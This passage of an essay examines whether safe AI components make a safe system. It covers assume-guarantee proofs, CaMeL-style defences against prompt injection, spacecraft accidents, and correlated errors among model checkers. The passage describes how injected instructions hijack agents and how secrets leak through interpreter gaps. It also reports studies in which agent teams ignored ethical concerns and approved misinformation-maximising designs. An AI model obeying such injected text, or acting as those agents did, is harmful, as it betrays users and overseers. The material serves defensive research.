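The logged form also avoids the fidelity problem of explanations made after training, because it is the calculator's actual input. An auditor who has the form, the database entry and the doctor's request therefore knows everything that could have influenced the calculation. The log doesn't record why the reader chose 154 kilograms, but it shows exactly what followed from that choice.

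A narrow interface also limits how much undeclared information can pass through it. A field with 20 possible values carries at most about 4.3 bits (log₂ 20), so a reader that had picked up a hidden instruction from the notes could pass on very little of it. A paragraph of text, though pleasant for an auditor to read, can carry the whole instruction.

### Limiting each part's access

The reader needs the notes, but it doesn't need to order drugs or send email. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, distinguish three strengths of restriction. A *prompt-only* restriction is an instruction not to order drugs, and it depends on the model complying. With a *code-checked* restriction, the program rejects any order the model attempts, so the restriction fails only if the check has a bug. With a *capability-bound* restriction, the model has no tool for ordering drugs,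 so an auditor can confirm the restriction by looking at the list of tools, without predicting the model's behaviour.

Developers often leave out restrictions their systems need. Weng and colleagues studied 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a language model. One AI agent used a description that omitted the code's existing checks to work out what each call should guarantee. Another extracted the guarantees the code enforced, and a third compared the two lists. People reviewed every step. The programs ran checks before and after 82% of the calls, but only 5.3% of calls met every expected requirement. One coding agent, Codewhale, checked whether a reply contained code and then ran it without checking whether anyone had approved it.

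The 5.3% depends on how demanding the list of expected requirements was, which is partly a matter of judgement. The runtime tests are firmer evidence. The researchers tried to trigger 60 suspected weaknesses, of which 38 led to failures, and a small change to the code stopped each failure. So boundaries in the code make repairs easy, but they don't show that anyone has put adequate checks there.

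### Combining the results

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* turns checks on parts into a conclusion about the whole. Write ⟨*A*⟩ *M* ⟨*B*⟩ for the claim that whenever condition *A* holds for the inputs of part *M*, condition *B* holds for its outputs. For two parts in sequence, the rule is

$$\frac{\langle A\rangle\,M_1\,\langle B\rangle \qquad\qquad \langle B\rangle\,M_2\,\langle G\rangle}{\langle A\rangle\;M_1\text{ then }M_2\;\langle G\rangle}.$$

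If both claims above the line are true, so is the one below it. In the hospital, *M*₁ is the reader and *M*₂ is everything after it:

- *A*: the notes state the patient's details correctly, with units.
- *B*: every field on the form matches the notes.
- *G*: any dose the assistant recommends is within the database's limits for this patient.

Testers establish the first claim by studying the reader and the second by studying the other parts. The rule checker makes the second claim much easier to prove because it blocks every dose outside the limits. *G* therefore holds whenever the form and the checker are correct, even if the calculator is wrong.

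The proof does not establish whether the database's limits are medically sound or whether the drug suits the patient. It also depends on someone showing that each assumption holds. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, defines a contract as satisfied whenever "if the assumption holds, then the guarantee holds" is true. By that definition, a part whose assumption is false satisfies its contract whatever it does. A calculator that receives 154 kilograms as the weight of a 70-kilogram patient satisfies its contract even though it produces an overdose. The hospital is responsible for ensuring that *A* holds, because no part of the assistant can check whether a nurse wrote down the right weight.

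Engineers have used such proofs for decades on systems whose parts run at the same time. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls adapting them to language models an open challenge because the models' outputs vary. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) instead applies contracts to the record of an agent's tool calls. In its example, the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation and requires the agent to keep refunds within the authorised limit. Software can check this for each refund without examining the inside of the model.

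### Adding up failure rates

No tester can show that the record reader always fills in the form correctly, so the first claim in the proof has to become a rate. Let *Fᵢ* be the event that part *i* breaks its guarantee on a given case even though its assumption held. If the whole can fail only when at least one part does, then

$$P(\text{whole fails}) \le P(F_1)+P(F_2)+\dots+P(F_k).$$

Suppose the reader gets at most one form in 1,000 wrong, the hospital's copy of the database gives an outdated limit in at most one case in 10,000, and exhaustive tests have ruled out errors in the checker. If the notes are right, the assistant then recommends a dose outside the correct limits for at most 11 patients in 10,000, which is the sum of the two error rates. This bound holds even if the failures are not independent, because overlapping failures only bring the true rate below the sum.

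The sum is valid only if all the rates refer to the same cases. A reader tested on typed notes may do much worse on scanned handwriting, and the hospital needs the rate for its own mixture of the two. Each part's guarantee must also cover everything the next part assumes, or the whole system can fail even when every part meets its guarantee. The sum also doesn't account for the reader's mistakes that the checker catches. Multiplying the two failure rates would account for them, but it would be wrong here because the checker reads the same form and would pass a dose based on the wrong weight.

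Splitting a system can increase the number of trials that sampling requires. Under the 3/*n* bound, testers need about 3,000 clean trials of the whole system to show with 95% confidence that it fails at most once in 1,000 trials. If they split the system into two parts that they can only sample, they might allow each part one failure in 2,000 and a 2.5% chance of a misleadingly clean sample. Each part then needs −ln(0.025) × 2,000, or about 7,400, clean trials, for a total of about 14,800. Modules therefore save work when testers can check some parts exhaustively, judge the parts' results with less effort, or reuse old tests after a change.

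Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose this kind of reasoning for agents that act in the physical world. In their example, a language model plans a care robot's visits to three rooms. One layer checks the plan against the carer's instructions and the home's rules. The next compares it with current conditions and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The last controls the robot's movements. Each layer's guarantee is the next one's assumption, so the probability that all three hold is exactly

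$$P(G_1)\,P(G_2\mid G_1)\,P(G_3\mid G_1,G_2).$$

Each later factor is the rate for cases in which the earlier layers worked. An auditor who knows only the three separate probabilities can still add the failure rates to get a lower bound. If each layer holds with probability 0.99, all three hold with probability at least 0.97. Bensalem and colleagues present an architecture but no measured rates. They list two problems as unsolved, which are how to estimate the rates when successive cases resemble each other and what to do when conditions drift after release.

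### When the specification is vague

If the hospital adds an adviser, a second language model that must "give good advice" about the treatment, the proof fails because *G* is no longer a condition that testers can check. One doctor might call 1% of the answers bad and another 10%, so the adviser has no definite failure rate to add to the sum. Engineers also cannot show that good advice satisfies the next part's assumption.

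Stoica and colleagues think missing specifications are the main obstacle to modular systems built from language models. They argue that nobody can say what a combination of components will do without being able to say what each one should do. Randomness is a smaller problem, since a statistical specification can still be exact. Queueing theory, for example, predicts average waiting times precisely for customers who arrive at random.

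One suggestion is to replace vague requirements with conditions that a program can check. A car dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a customer a late-model Chevrolet for $1, and a rule that every offer must exceed a minimum price would have blocked the deal. Such rules usually catch only some errors, because an offer can exceed the minimum and still describe the wrong car. Fixed output formats catch even fewer, since they mostly check form and ignore meaning. For example, "Weight: 154" fits the hospital's format but doesn't give a unit. Even if every step passes its check, the whole may still be wrong because a necessary step is missing.

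An auditor could test whether the adviser meets narrower conditions, such as citing a passage from the hospital's guidelines and never naming a drug that the checker would block. But these conditions leave out most of what doctors would want from advice. Stoica and colleagues acknowledge that much of the success of language models comes from their use on tasks nobody has defined precisely. Premise 4 is therefore easiest to satisfy for precisely defined tasks, which have the least need for a language model.

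### CaMeL, a system built this way

One way around the difficulty is to prove something narrower than good performance and have simple code enforce it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, applies this approach to agents that read untrusted material. Its system, CaMeL, defends against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and the model that reads them obeys.

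Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate CaMeL with a plan to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a message about a meeting. The work is divided among several parts:

- A *privileged* language model sees the user's request but none of the channel's messages. It writes a short program: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message.
- A *quarantined* language model reads the channel's messages and returns an address. It has no tools.
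- An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It labels every value with its source and with the people allowed to read it.
- *Policies*, also ordinary software, examine the labels before each tool call and allow or refuse it.

An attacker who posts "forward all messages to me" in the channel can reach only the quarantined model, which can't forward anything. The interpreter runs only the steps in the program, which the privileged model wrote before anyone opened the channel. Security researchers call this property *control-flow integrity*. It holds even if the attacker completely controls the quarantined model, so nobody has to test or understand that model to rely on this property. Premises 2 and 3 don't apply to CaMeL in this respect because its guarantee doesn't depend on what the neural network has learned.

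Control-flow integrity doesn't guarantee correct values. The attacker can still make the quarantined model return a false address for Bob, and the planned message goes to the wrong person. The policies are meant to prevent this, for instance by blocking messages to an address that came from an untrusted source. But such a policy would also block the legitimate task, since Bob's real address comes from the same source.

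Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured how much each layer contributes in simulated banking tasks. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a task with an attack, the attack needed a step that an honest plan would never include, so separating the two models should be enough to stop it. In the other 47, the plan already contained the steps the attacker needed, so only the policies could help.

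The separation failed in two runs. The user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every available tool. The file's instructions could then determine which tool was used without violating control-flow integrity, because the program already allowed all of them.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in the interpreter. It marks a variable as secret when a step that depends on a secret changes the variable, but not when that step is skipped. An unchanged variable can therefore reveal whether an account balance is above a threshold. CaMeL also reruns failed programs in a loop that the interpreter doesn't monitor. Each refusal can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated runs can reveal all of it. These are ordinary software bugs and design flaws, which people found by reading the code and can fix in one place.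 These flaws also show that someone has to verify that the interpreter enforces what it is supposed to. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL trusts the user's own request, which may contain text pasted from elsewhere.

### What the defence costs

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) compared task success with and without CaMeL on 97 everyday office, banking and travel tasks. An orchestrating agent divided the tasks among specialised agents. They set no policies, so the drop in task success with CaMeL comes from the separation alone.

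| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (45 tasks it did not refuse) | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% |

Most of the failures arose because the privileged model has to finish its plan before it receives any data. If a patient's notes mention dialysis, an ordinary agent can look up the special dosing rules, but CaMeL can do so only if its plan already contains that branch. Stronger models include more branches in their plans, which probably explains their smaller losses. But the pattern isn't uniform on a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, where Fable 5 fell from 88.4% to 67.0% and GPT-5.5 fell from 87.5% to 82.1%.

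Policies further reduce the number of tasks CaMeL completes. When Garby and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.2 on the banking tasks, it completed 32 of 48 attempts without policies and 18 with them. *SecureClaw* (2026), which adapted CaMeL's published code for its comparison, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

The benefit also depends on the model. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, attacks on agents without CaMeL succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The newest models may still need CaMeL, because these were fixed attacks from a public benchmark. In a large competition where attackers could adapt, some attacks succeeded against every leading model tested. Unlike a benchmark result, CaMeL's guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

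### Successors in 2026

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one protected agent gives work to another. In their demonstration, one agent fetched job applicants' details from a database that contained a hidden instruction. The orchestrator included a summary of the details in its request to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the hidden instruction and planned an extra email to the attacker. In assume-guarantee terms, the notification agent assumed that its instructions were trustworthy, but the orchestrator had not guaranteed this. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and its interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This stopped the few attacks that had succeeded against individually protected agents. GPT-5.5's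 task success fell further, from 73.2% to 66.0%, and Fable 5's stayed the same.

Because CaMeL writes its plan in advance, other software can inspect the plan before anything happens. CaMeLoT, the system that Nikolaou and colleagues built, converts the plan into a diagram of every path it could take and checks the paths against rules about order. For the hospital, one rule might be

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{order dose} \Rightarrow \text{allergies checked}),$$

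which means that at every point on every path, the assistant orders a dose only if it has already checked for allergies. If some path breaks the rule, the privileged model receives that path as a counterexample and revises the plan. CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. *SPA* (2026) makes a similar check for agents that keep information between requests, and shows the planner only descriptions of what they have stored.

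Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proves results of the kind premise 4 needs. A theorem divides the security of an agent into one obligation on the agent and another on the software that monitors its tool calls, so that each can be proved separately. In the main application, the monitor withdraws every tool that an attacker could misuse as soon as the agent first reads untrusted material, and never restores it. An injected instruction then reveals nothing to the attacker that the planned task wouldn't have revealed. However, an agent that has to answer an email after reading it would lose its ability to reply. The proof also assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the model's decision whether to obey doesn't depend on secrets. Even a useless monitor that refuses every call counts as perfectly secure, so a proof of security doesn't show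 that the agent can do its job.

The approach is harder to extend to agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the planner can't see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out branches for whatever might appear. This took about 41 tool calls per plan, compared with 5 in the office tasks. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do unaided, the protected version completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five. Attackers could still influence which branch the agent took. For example, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement led the agent to click through to the attacker's site, as its plan for cookie notices allowed.

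Randori, an agent built by Garby and colleagues, offers the best combination of proven security and performance so far. It is built on an interpreter whose security they proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. With its protections on, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking attempts using GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. It did better partly because its planner can declare in advance that a particular piece of untrusted data is acceptable for a particular use.

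Attacks on Randori succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and pay the bill described there, and the attacker had replaced the bill. The CaMeL paper describes the same case and places it outside the threats CaMeL was meant to stop. The interpreter can prove that the payment details came from the file, but no rule about sources can determine whether the bill is genuine, because that depends on the bill's meaning.

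## Whether safe parts make a safe whole

According to premise 4, people can check the parts of a system and then combine the results into a conclusion about the whole. The hospital's engineers relied on this when they added up failure rates. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, gives reasons to doubt the premise in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*. She examined five spacecraft and rocket accidents from 1996 to 1999 and found that in most cases the hardware and software had operated according to their specifications, and the disaster came from their combined behaviour. She calls such events *system accidents*.

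One of the five was the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4 and still contained a function that the new rocket didn't need. About 37 seconds after ignition, that function received a value the designers had not expected, and the guidance computer shut itself down. The designers had intended it to do this because they assumed that any such error would be a random hardware fault and that the backup computer would take over. But the backup ran the same software on the same value, so it shut down too.

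Leveson concludes that safety belongs to a system and not to its components. In MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, she traces this approach to the engineers who built American ballistic missiles in the 1950s. Her book *Engineering a Safer World*, quoted in *System safety* (2018), adds that improving one subsystem can make the whole worse. For example, if the hospital made its rule checker stricter, doctors might see so many false alarms that they start overriding it by habit.

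### How Mars Polar Lander probably crashed

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and NASA never heard from it again. The *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's Special Review Board, finds "little doubt" about the probable cause, although the lander sent no data during its descent that could confirm it.

Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, which briefly triggered false signals from the sensors, as engineers knew it would. The flight software read each sensor 100 times a second and recorded a landing whenever one sensor gave two touchdown readings in a row. It was meant to act on the sensors only once the lander was down to 40 metres. At that height it first checked whether any sensor was signalling touchdown, which would have meant a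 faulty sensor. But the false signals had ended about a minute earlier, so the sensors passed. The software then found the recorded landing and stopped the engines. The lander fell the rest of the way and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

No component had broken. The system requirements prohibited the software from using the sensor data before the final metres of the descent, but the separate software requirements document omitted this rule. The Special Review Board explains that, as a result, nobody tested for it, either in the software alone or in the whole lander. Engineers had the software start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere because sudden changes in the computer's workload had caused trouble on previous missions. A single line of code that cleared the stored value would have prevented the crash, and programmers added that line for the next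 lander.

This case doesn't refute assume-guarantee reasoning, because a proof that the engines would stop only on the ground would have needed the false assumption that two touchdown readings in a row mean a landing. Anyone who knew the sensors could have caught the error. The rule for combining results is sound, but engineers can't use it to find assumptions they have forgotten to write down.

### What goes wrong in teams of AI agents

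AI developers often build systems in which several language models take different roles and send each other messages. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 traces, or records of such systems running, from seven popular frameworks. They identified 14 kinds of failure by closely studying a smaller set of traces, then used a language model to label the full collection.

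| Category | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent disregards its task or role |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent ignores or withholds information |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Nobody checks the result properly |

The middle category is closest to Leveson's system accidents. But the shares don't measure how often teams fail, and most of the failures are unfinished or incorrect tasks, which aren't necessarily dangerous. Some failures are also the fault of a single agent, such as one that disregards its instructions, whatever the other agents do.

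The agents in these teams share a workspace, whereas *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that keep their information private and work for different people. This separation rules out some of the failures that Cemri and colleagues describe, such as losing the shared conversation history. It also creates new ones, because an action that is faithful to one person can be a failure for another. For example, a buyer's agent that conceals the buyer's budget serves the buyer but may cause the seller's agent to fail.

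Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic and elsewhere, measured more directly whether good conduct carries over from single agents to teams. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, they gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model. In ten tasks, the agents wrote business proposals for situations based on American enforcement cases. One of these tasks was to raise a regional bank's profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory loans. In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software. One program recommended news articles from a collection in which false stories attracted more views. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

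Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. Proposals were scored from 0 to 1 on how well they agreed with the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude, and teams scored 0.48 lower. Software was scored on recommending fewer false stories or missing fewer sepsis cases, and teams scored about 0.15 lower on each. Single agents refused more often, but refusals explained only about 22% of the gap on the proposals. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing their source also found the teams' proposals less ethical, at 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

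The transcripts suggest why. Managers divided the work, so agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, didn't consider the ethics of the whole plan. When other agents raised concerns by email, their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation. The agent reviewing it had written a more balanced algorithm itself, but approved the proposal without mentioning that the two conflicted.

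Shen and colleagues conclude that "alignment does not compose by default", but the gap they found depended on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it almost disappeared for the proposals (0.045) and the sepsis program (0.007), though it remained about 0.14 for news recommendations. The GPT models they tested showed no consistent gap, partly because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone. Anthropic has since replaced both Claude models, so the size of the gap today is unknown. The experiment is strong evidence against assuming that a team of well-behaved models will behave well. It is weaker evidence against modules with narrow jobs and interfaces, because prompted teams are among the loosest designs that people call modular.

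### Following effects through a chain

Several companies may supply the components of one AI product. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, by Anna Neumann and Jatinder Singh, illustrates the consequences with an invented support chatbot at a workplace. An employee who has had a stressful week writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A classifier from another company wrongly labels this a mental health crisis. A language model then writes a response to the crisis, and the employer receives a formal report on the employee.

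Neumann and Singh argue that such a case would be hard to diagnose with the usual audits. An auditor who tests only the language model sees a suitable reply to a crisis. One who tests the finished chatbot may see that it overreacts, but not which step turned stress into a crisis. Each company sees mainly the components it manages, so perhaps nobody can follow the message through the whole system. They therefore want audits to trace how each component changes the meaning of its input, as well as testing the components and the finished product.

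Agents that choose their own tools make this harder, because the chain may not exist until a request arrives. CaMeL partly avoids the problem by fixing its plan in advance. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that a system's predictions can also change the data it later receives, as they would have in Lipton's pneumonia example. An auditor who examined each component only once, before release, would miss such changes.

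### Why several checkers may add little

Developers often respond to unreliable parts by adding checkers. Suppose three language models review some code and each misses 10% of the errors. If their misses are independent, the share that all three miss is

$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1=0.001,$$

or 0.1%. Now suppose that each further checker misses an already missed error 60% of the time. The share becomes

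$$0.1\times0.6\times0.6=0.036,$$

or 3.6%, which is 36 times as much. The second and third checkers are still useful, since they catch nearly two thirds of what the first one missed. But it would take ten checkers to reach the 0.1% that independence promised for three. Even that is probably optimistic, because errors that get past several checkers tend to be the hardest to see. If no available model can recognise a certain 3% of errors, adding more models will never reduce the share below 3%.

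The 60% in this calculation is an assumption. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also reports a figure of 60%, but for how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. That is an average across 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard called Helm, where random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer choices per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. These rates cover only cases where both models failed, so they don't show how often a second model fails when the first one has.

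A checker that works out its own answer and compares it with the original approves an error only when it makes the same one. Suppose the checker is wrong on half the questions that the first model got wrong, and picks the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. It then approves 30% of the first model's errors (0.5 × 0.6). Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

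More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys, since two models that correctly answer a wrongly marked question are counted as sharing an error. But if the trend is real, better checkers will each miss fewer errors, but their mistakes will be less independent.

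People who favour panels of models often appeal to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If an odd number *n* of voters choose between two answers, and each is right with probability *p* independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If voters are independent and each is right with probability *p* above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as voters join. With *p* at 0.7, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters and 90% with nine. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses similar reasoning to seek reliability through redundancy and consensus among agents.

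In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested the independence assumption on nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The real panel reached 72.0%, and its best member alone reached 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, but developers need correct answers to identify the best model.

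To express the loss as a number of votes, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\varphi},$$

where *k* is the number of judges and $\bar\varphi$ is the average correlation between their errors. The measured correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited supply of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, when independence predicts fewer than one. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

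The test may exaggerate the problem, because a third of the items Kohli chose were those on which people disagreed most, and a model counted as wrong if it sided with a human minority. Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the panel was also worth about two votes in a separate test of choosing the better of two responses, and differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the lost accuracy. The independence condition of Condorcet's theorem fails badly for these models, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a panel of nine to be much safer than a panel of two.

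Letting the judges talk to each other can make their decisions worse. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment in which criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. Safety checks can avoid this by letting any one checker stop an action, but then false alarms accumulate. If three independent checkers each object to 5% of good actions, together they block about 14% of them.

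### What a message means to its receiver

An auditor who reads every message between two modules may still not know how the receiver uses them. Suppose a hospital patient's notes don't mention allergies. The record reader's instructions are to report the allergies in the notes, so it writes "none". The rule checker treats "none" as meaning that a doctor asked and the patient has no allergies, so it permits penicillin. Both modules have met their specifications, and the log looks normal.

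Mars Climate Orbiter, a companion to Mars Polar Lander, was lost for the same kind of reason. A ground file gave the performance of its thrusters in English units, but the software that calculated its path expected metric units. Learned modules add another difficulty because their use of a word can change with context, by a rule nobody has written down. In one case from the forecasting experiment, a stage passed on little real evidence, and later stages turned it into a confident probability without checking. The number would have looked carefully worked out to someone reading the final message.

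Testers can find out how a receiver interprets a message by changing the message. If they replace "none" with "unknown" and the checker still permits penicillin, the checker isn't distinguishing between the two as a reader would assume. This works well for a field with a few values, but a paragraph has too many variations to try. If developers have trained the modules together, the modules may also use the wording in a way that its ordinary meaning doesn't suggest, much as the modules that Subramanian and colleagues studied came to behave differently from what their labels described.

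Ivan Vendrov discussed *factored cognition*, the idea of dividing difficult thinking into small steps that can each be understood separately, in an online exchange. The other participant objected that combining interpretable pieces doesn't necessarily produce an interpretable system. Vendrov agreed, but replied that people can choose to combine them in a way that does, as they have with chip factories, the Linux kernel and military operations. The other participant called this a hard, open research problem. Vendrov thought it was mostly engineering, since people have already built enormous systems that others can understand.

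Vendrov's examples show that size alone is no obstacle. However, programmers wrote the Linux kernel's functions to do stated jobs, and soldiers share a language and training with their commanders. A module that contains a language model has neither kind of support to the same degree. His examples therefore apply best to systems that rely mostly on ordinary software and use learned parts only for narrow tasks. He thought the greater danger was that equally powerful systems nobody can interpret might be much easier to build.

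### Repairing the inference from parts to whole

*Typed interfaces* restore agreement between modules about the form of their messages by accepting only a declared form. They would have helped Mars Climate Orbiter if the type had included the unit, because the software could then have rejected or converted the figures in English units. They wouldn't have helped Mars Polar Lander, because "touchdown: true" was a valid message but false. *MASLab* (2025) found that when one agent system ran on a small language model, format errors caused 57% of its failures on a set of mathematics problems. Wrong answers, which a strict interface can't catch, caused the rest.

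*Maat* (2026) goes further by having ordinary software check a contract whenever one agent hands work to another. The software can verify that no required field is missing and that names stay consistent between handovers. This addresses some of the failures that Cemri and colleagues found, such as withheld information, but *Maat* doesn't claim to solve all of them. Cemri and colleagues consider standard message formats insufficient. The improvements they tried, including clearer roles and a different arrangement of agents, raised success by at most 15.6 percentage points.

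Using different models as checkers restores some independence, though less than one might expect from their different brands. In the data that Kim and colleagues analysed, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies, after allowing for other factors. The choice of pair still matters, because the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 among Kohli's nine judges. The most independent pair was therefore worth about 1.7 independent votes, and the least independent about 1.25. A different kind of checker, such as a program that runs the code under review, probably shares fewer blind spots with a language model than another language model does.

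Developers can also measure how independent their checkers are by planting 1,000 errors and counting how many get past all three. In the earlier example, about one would get through if the checkers were independent and about 36 under the 60% assumption, so the test would easily distinguish the two cases. But as in auditing games, planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Extra checkers can also introduce faults. NASA once flew an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, and every software problem in its flight tests came from the code that managed the two versions.

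Tests of the integrated system can reveal interactions that nobody thought to list, but engineers can miss them if they don't repeat a test after a repair, as happened with Mars Polar Lander. Easterbrook (2001) points out that the touchdown sensors were wired incorrectly during the integration tests, so they never produced their false signals. Engineers corrected the wiring but didn't repeat the full test. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) advises that such tests should normally be run again. After the crash, engineers twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander in a chamber at Martian temperatures, and both times the sensors produced signals that would have stopped the engines.

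Two tests were enough because the fault appeared almost every time. For a rare interaction, the 3/*n* bound applies to the whole system again, along with every other limit on testing. Failures in teams of agents can also be hard to notice. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing such teams, finds that failed runs often finish without any error signal, and that language models asked to judge the failures disagree about their causes. System tests also reduce the amount of work that modules save, since a change to one part can require a new test of the whole. Testing the whole system still takes less work with modules if the earlier tests let engineers concentrate on the boundaries.

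A *safety case* is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a whole system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts from what the system must never do, such as stop its engines in the air, and identifies which part prevents this, what that part assumes and who has checked the assumption. If no part implements a requirement, as happened with Mars Polar Lander, the argument has a visible gap. This approach fits Leveson's view that safety work should enforce constraints on a system's behaviour as well as prevent components from failing. For AI, a safety case would also have to cover model updates and the people around the models. Leveson's *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* criticises safety efforts that consider only technical components and assume that a system never changes.

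A safety case can look complete and still be wrong. Before Mars Polar Lander arrived, more than 50 senior engineers drew up a tree of the ways its landing could fail. The tree included a false touchdown signal, but the engineers read the manufacturer's description of the software and its testing and saw no reason for concern.

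## Modular designs proposed for advanced AI

The hospital assistant has one narrow job, and its engineers can say in advance what it must never do. AI safety researchers have also proposed modular designs for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. Some divide a large job among models with different roles. Others divide thinking itself, for example by separating a system's picture of the world from the part that acts. Most were first proposed without a working system, so their safety claims depend more on argument than on tests.

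### Services instead of an agent

Much early writing about very advanced AI imagined a single agent with lasting goals of its own. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, traces this picture to an idealised model of human decision-makers. He starts instead from the tasks AI systems perform, or the services they provide. Developing AI is itself a collection of tasks, so as AI takes over more of them, the technology can improve itself without anyone building an agent with that goal. Drexler calls the end point *comprehensive AI services*, in which many systems can together do whatever people need, including producing a new service when no existing one fits.

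*Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) defines a service as something that delivers a bounded result, using bounded resources, in a bounded time. For example, a translation service receives a text, returns a translation and stops, even if it translates better than any human. Only requests and results pass between services. Drexler's safety claim is that people can have the benefits of very capable AI without creating an agent with open-ended goals. They could still choose to build agents, which Drexler calls "a class of service-providing products" (quoted in the reference article *Comprehensive AI services*).

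The framework doesn't make the inner workings of a service readable, and limits on each service don't limit what the services can do in combination. For example, one service might spend an hour writing a ten-year plan, and another might carry out the next step of a plan. Both are bounded, but a short program that called the second service every morning would pursue the plan's goal for ten years.

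Drexler's slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) describe the framework as "mostly descriptive", so it is a forecast as well as a design. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* (2023), he thought the abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. A single language model can translate, write code and plan, so three apparent services may be one network with three sets of instructions, and all three would share any fault in its weights.

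Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that dividing a system into services fails because either the services "fail to capture the heart of intelligence" and are too weak to matter, or one of them contains enough general intelligence to raise the whole alignment problem (making an AI system pursue what people intend). He was replying to an imaginary Drexler and warned that he might be misrepresenting the real one.

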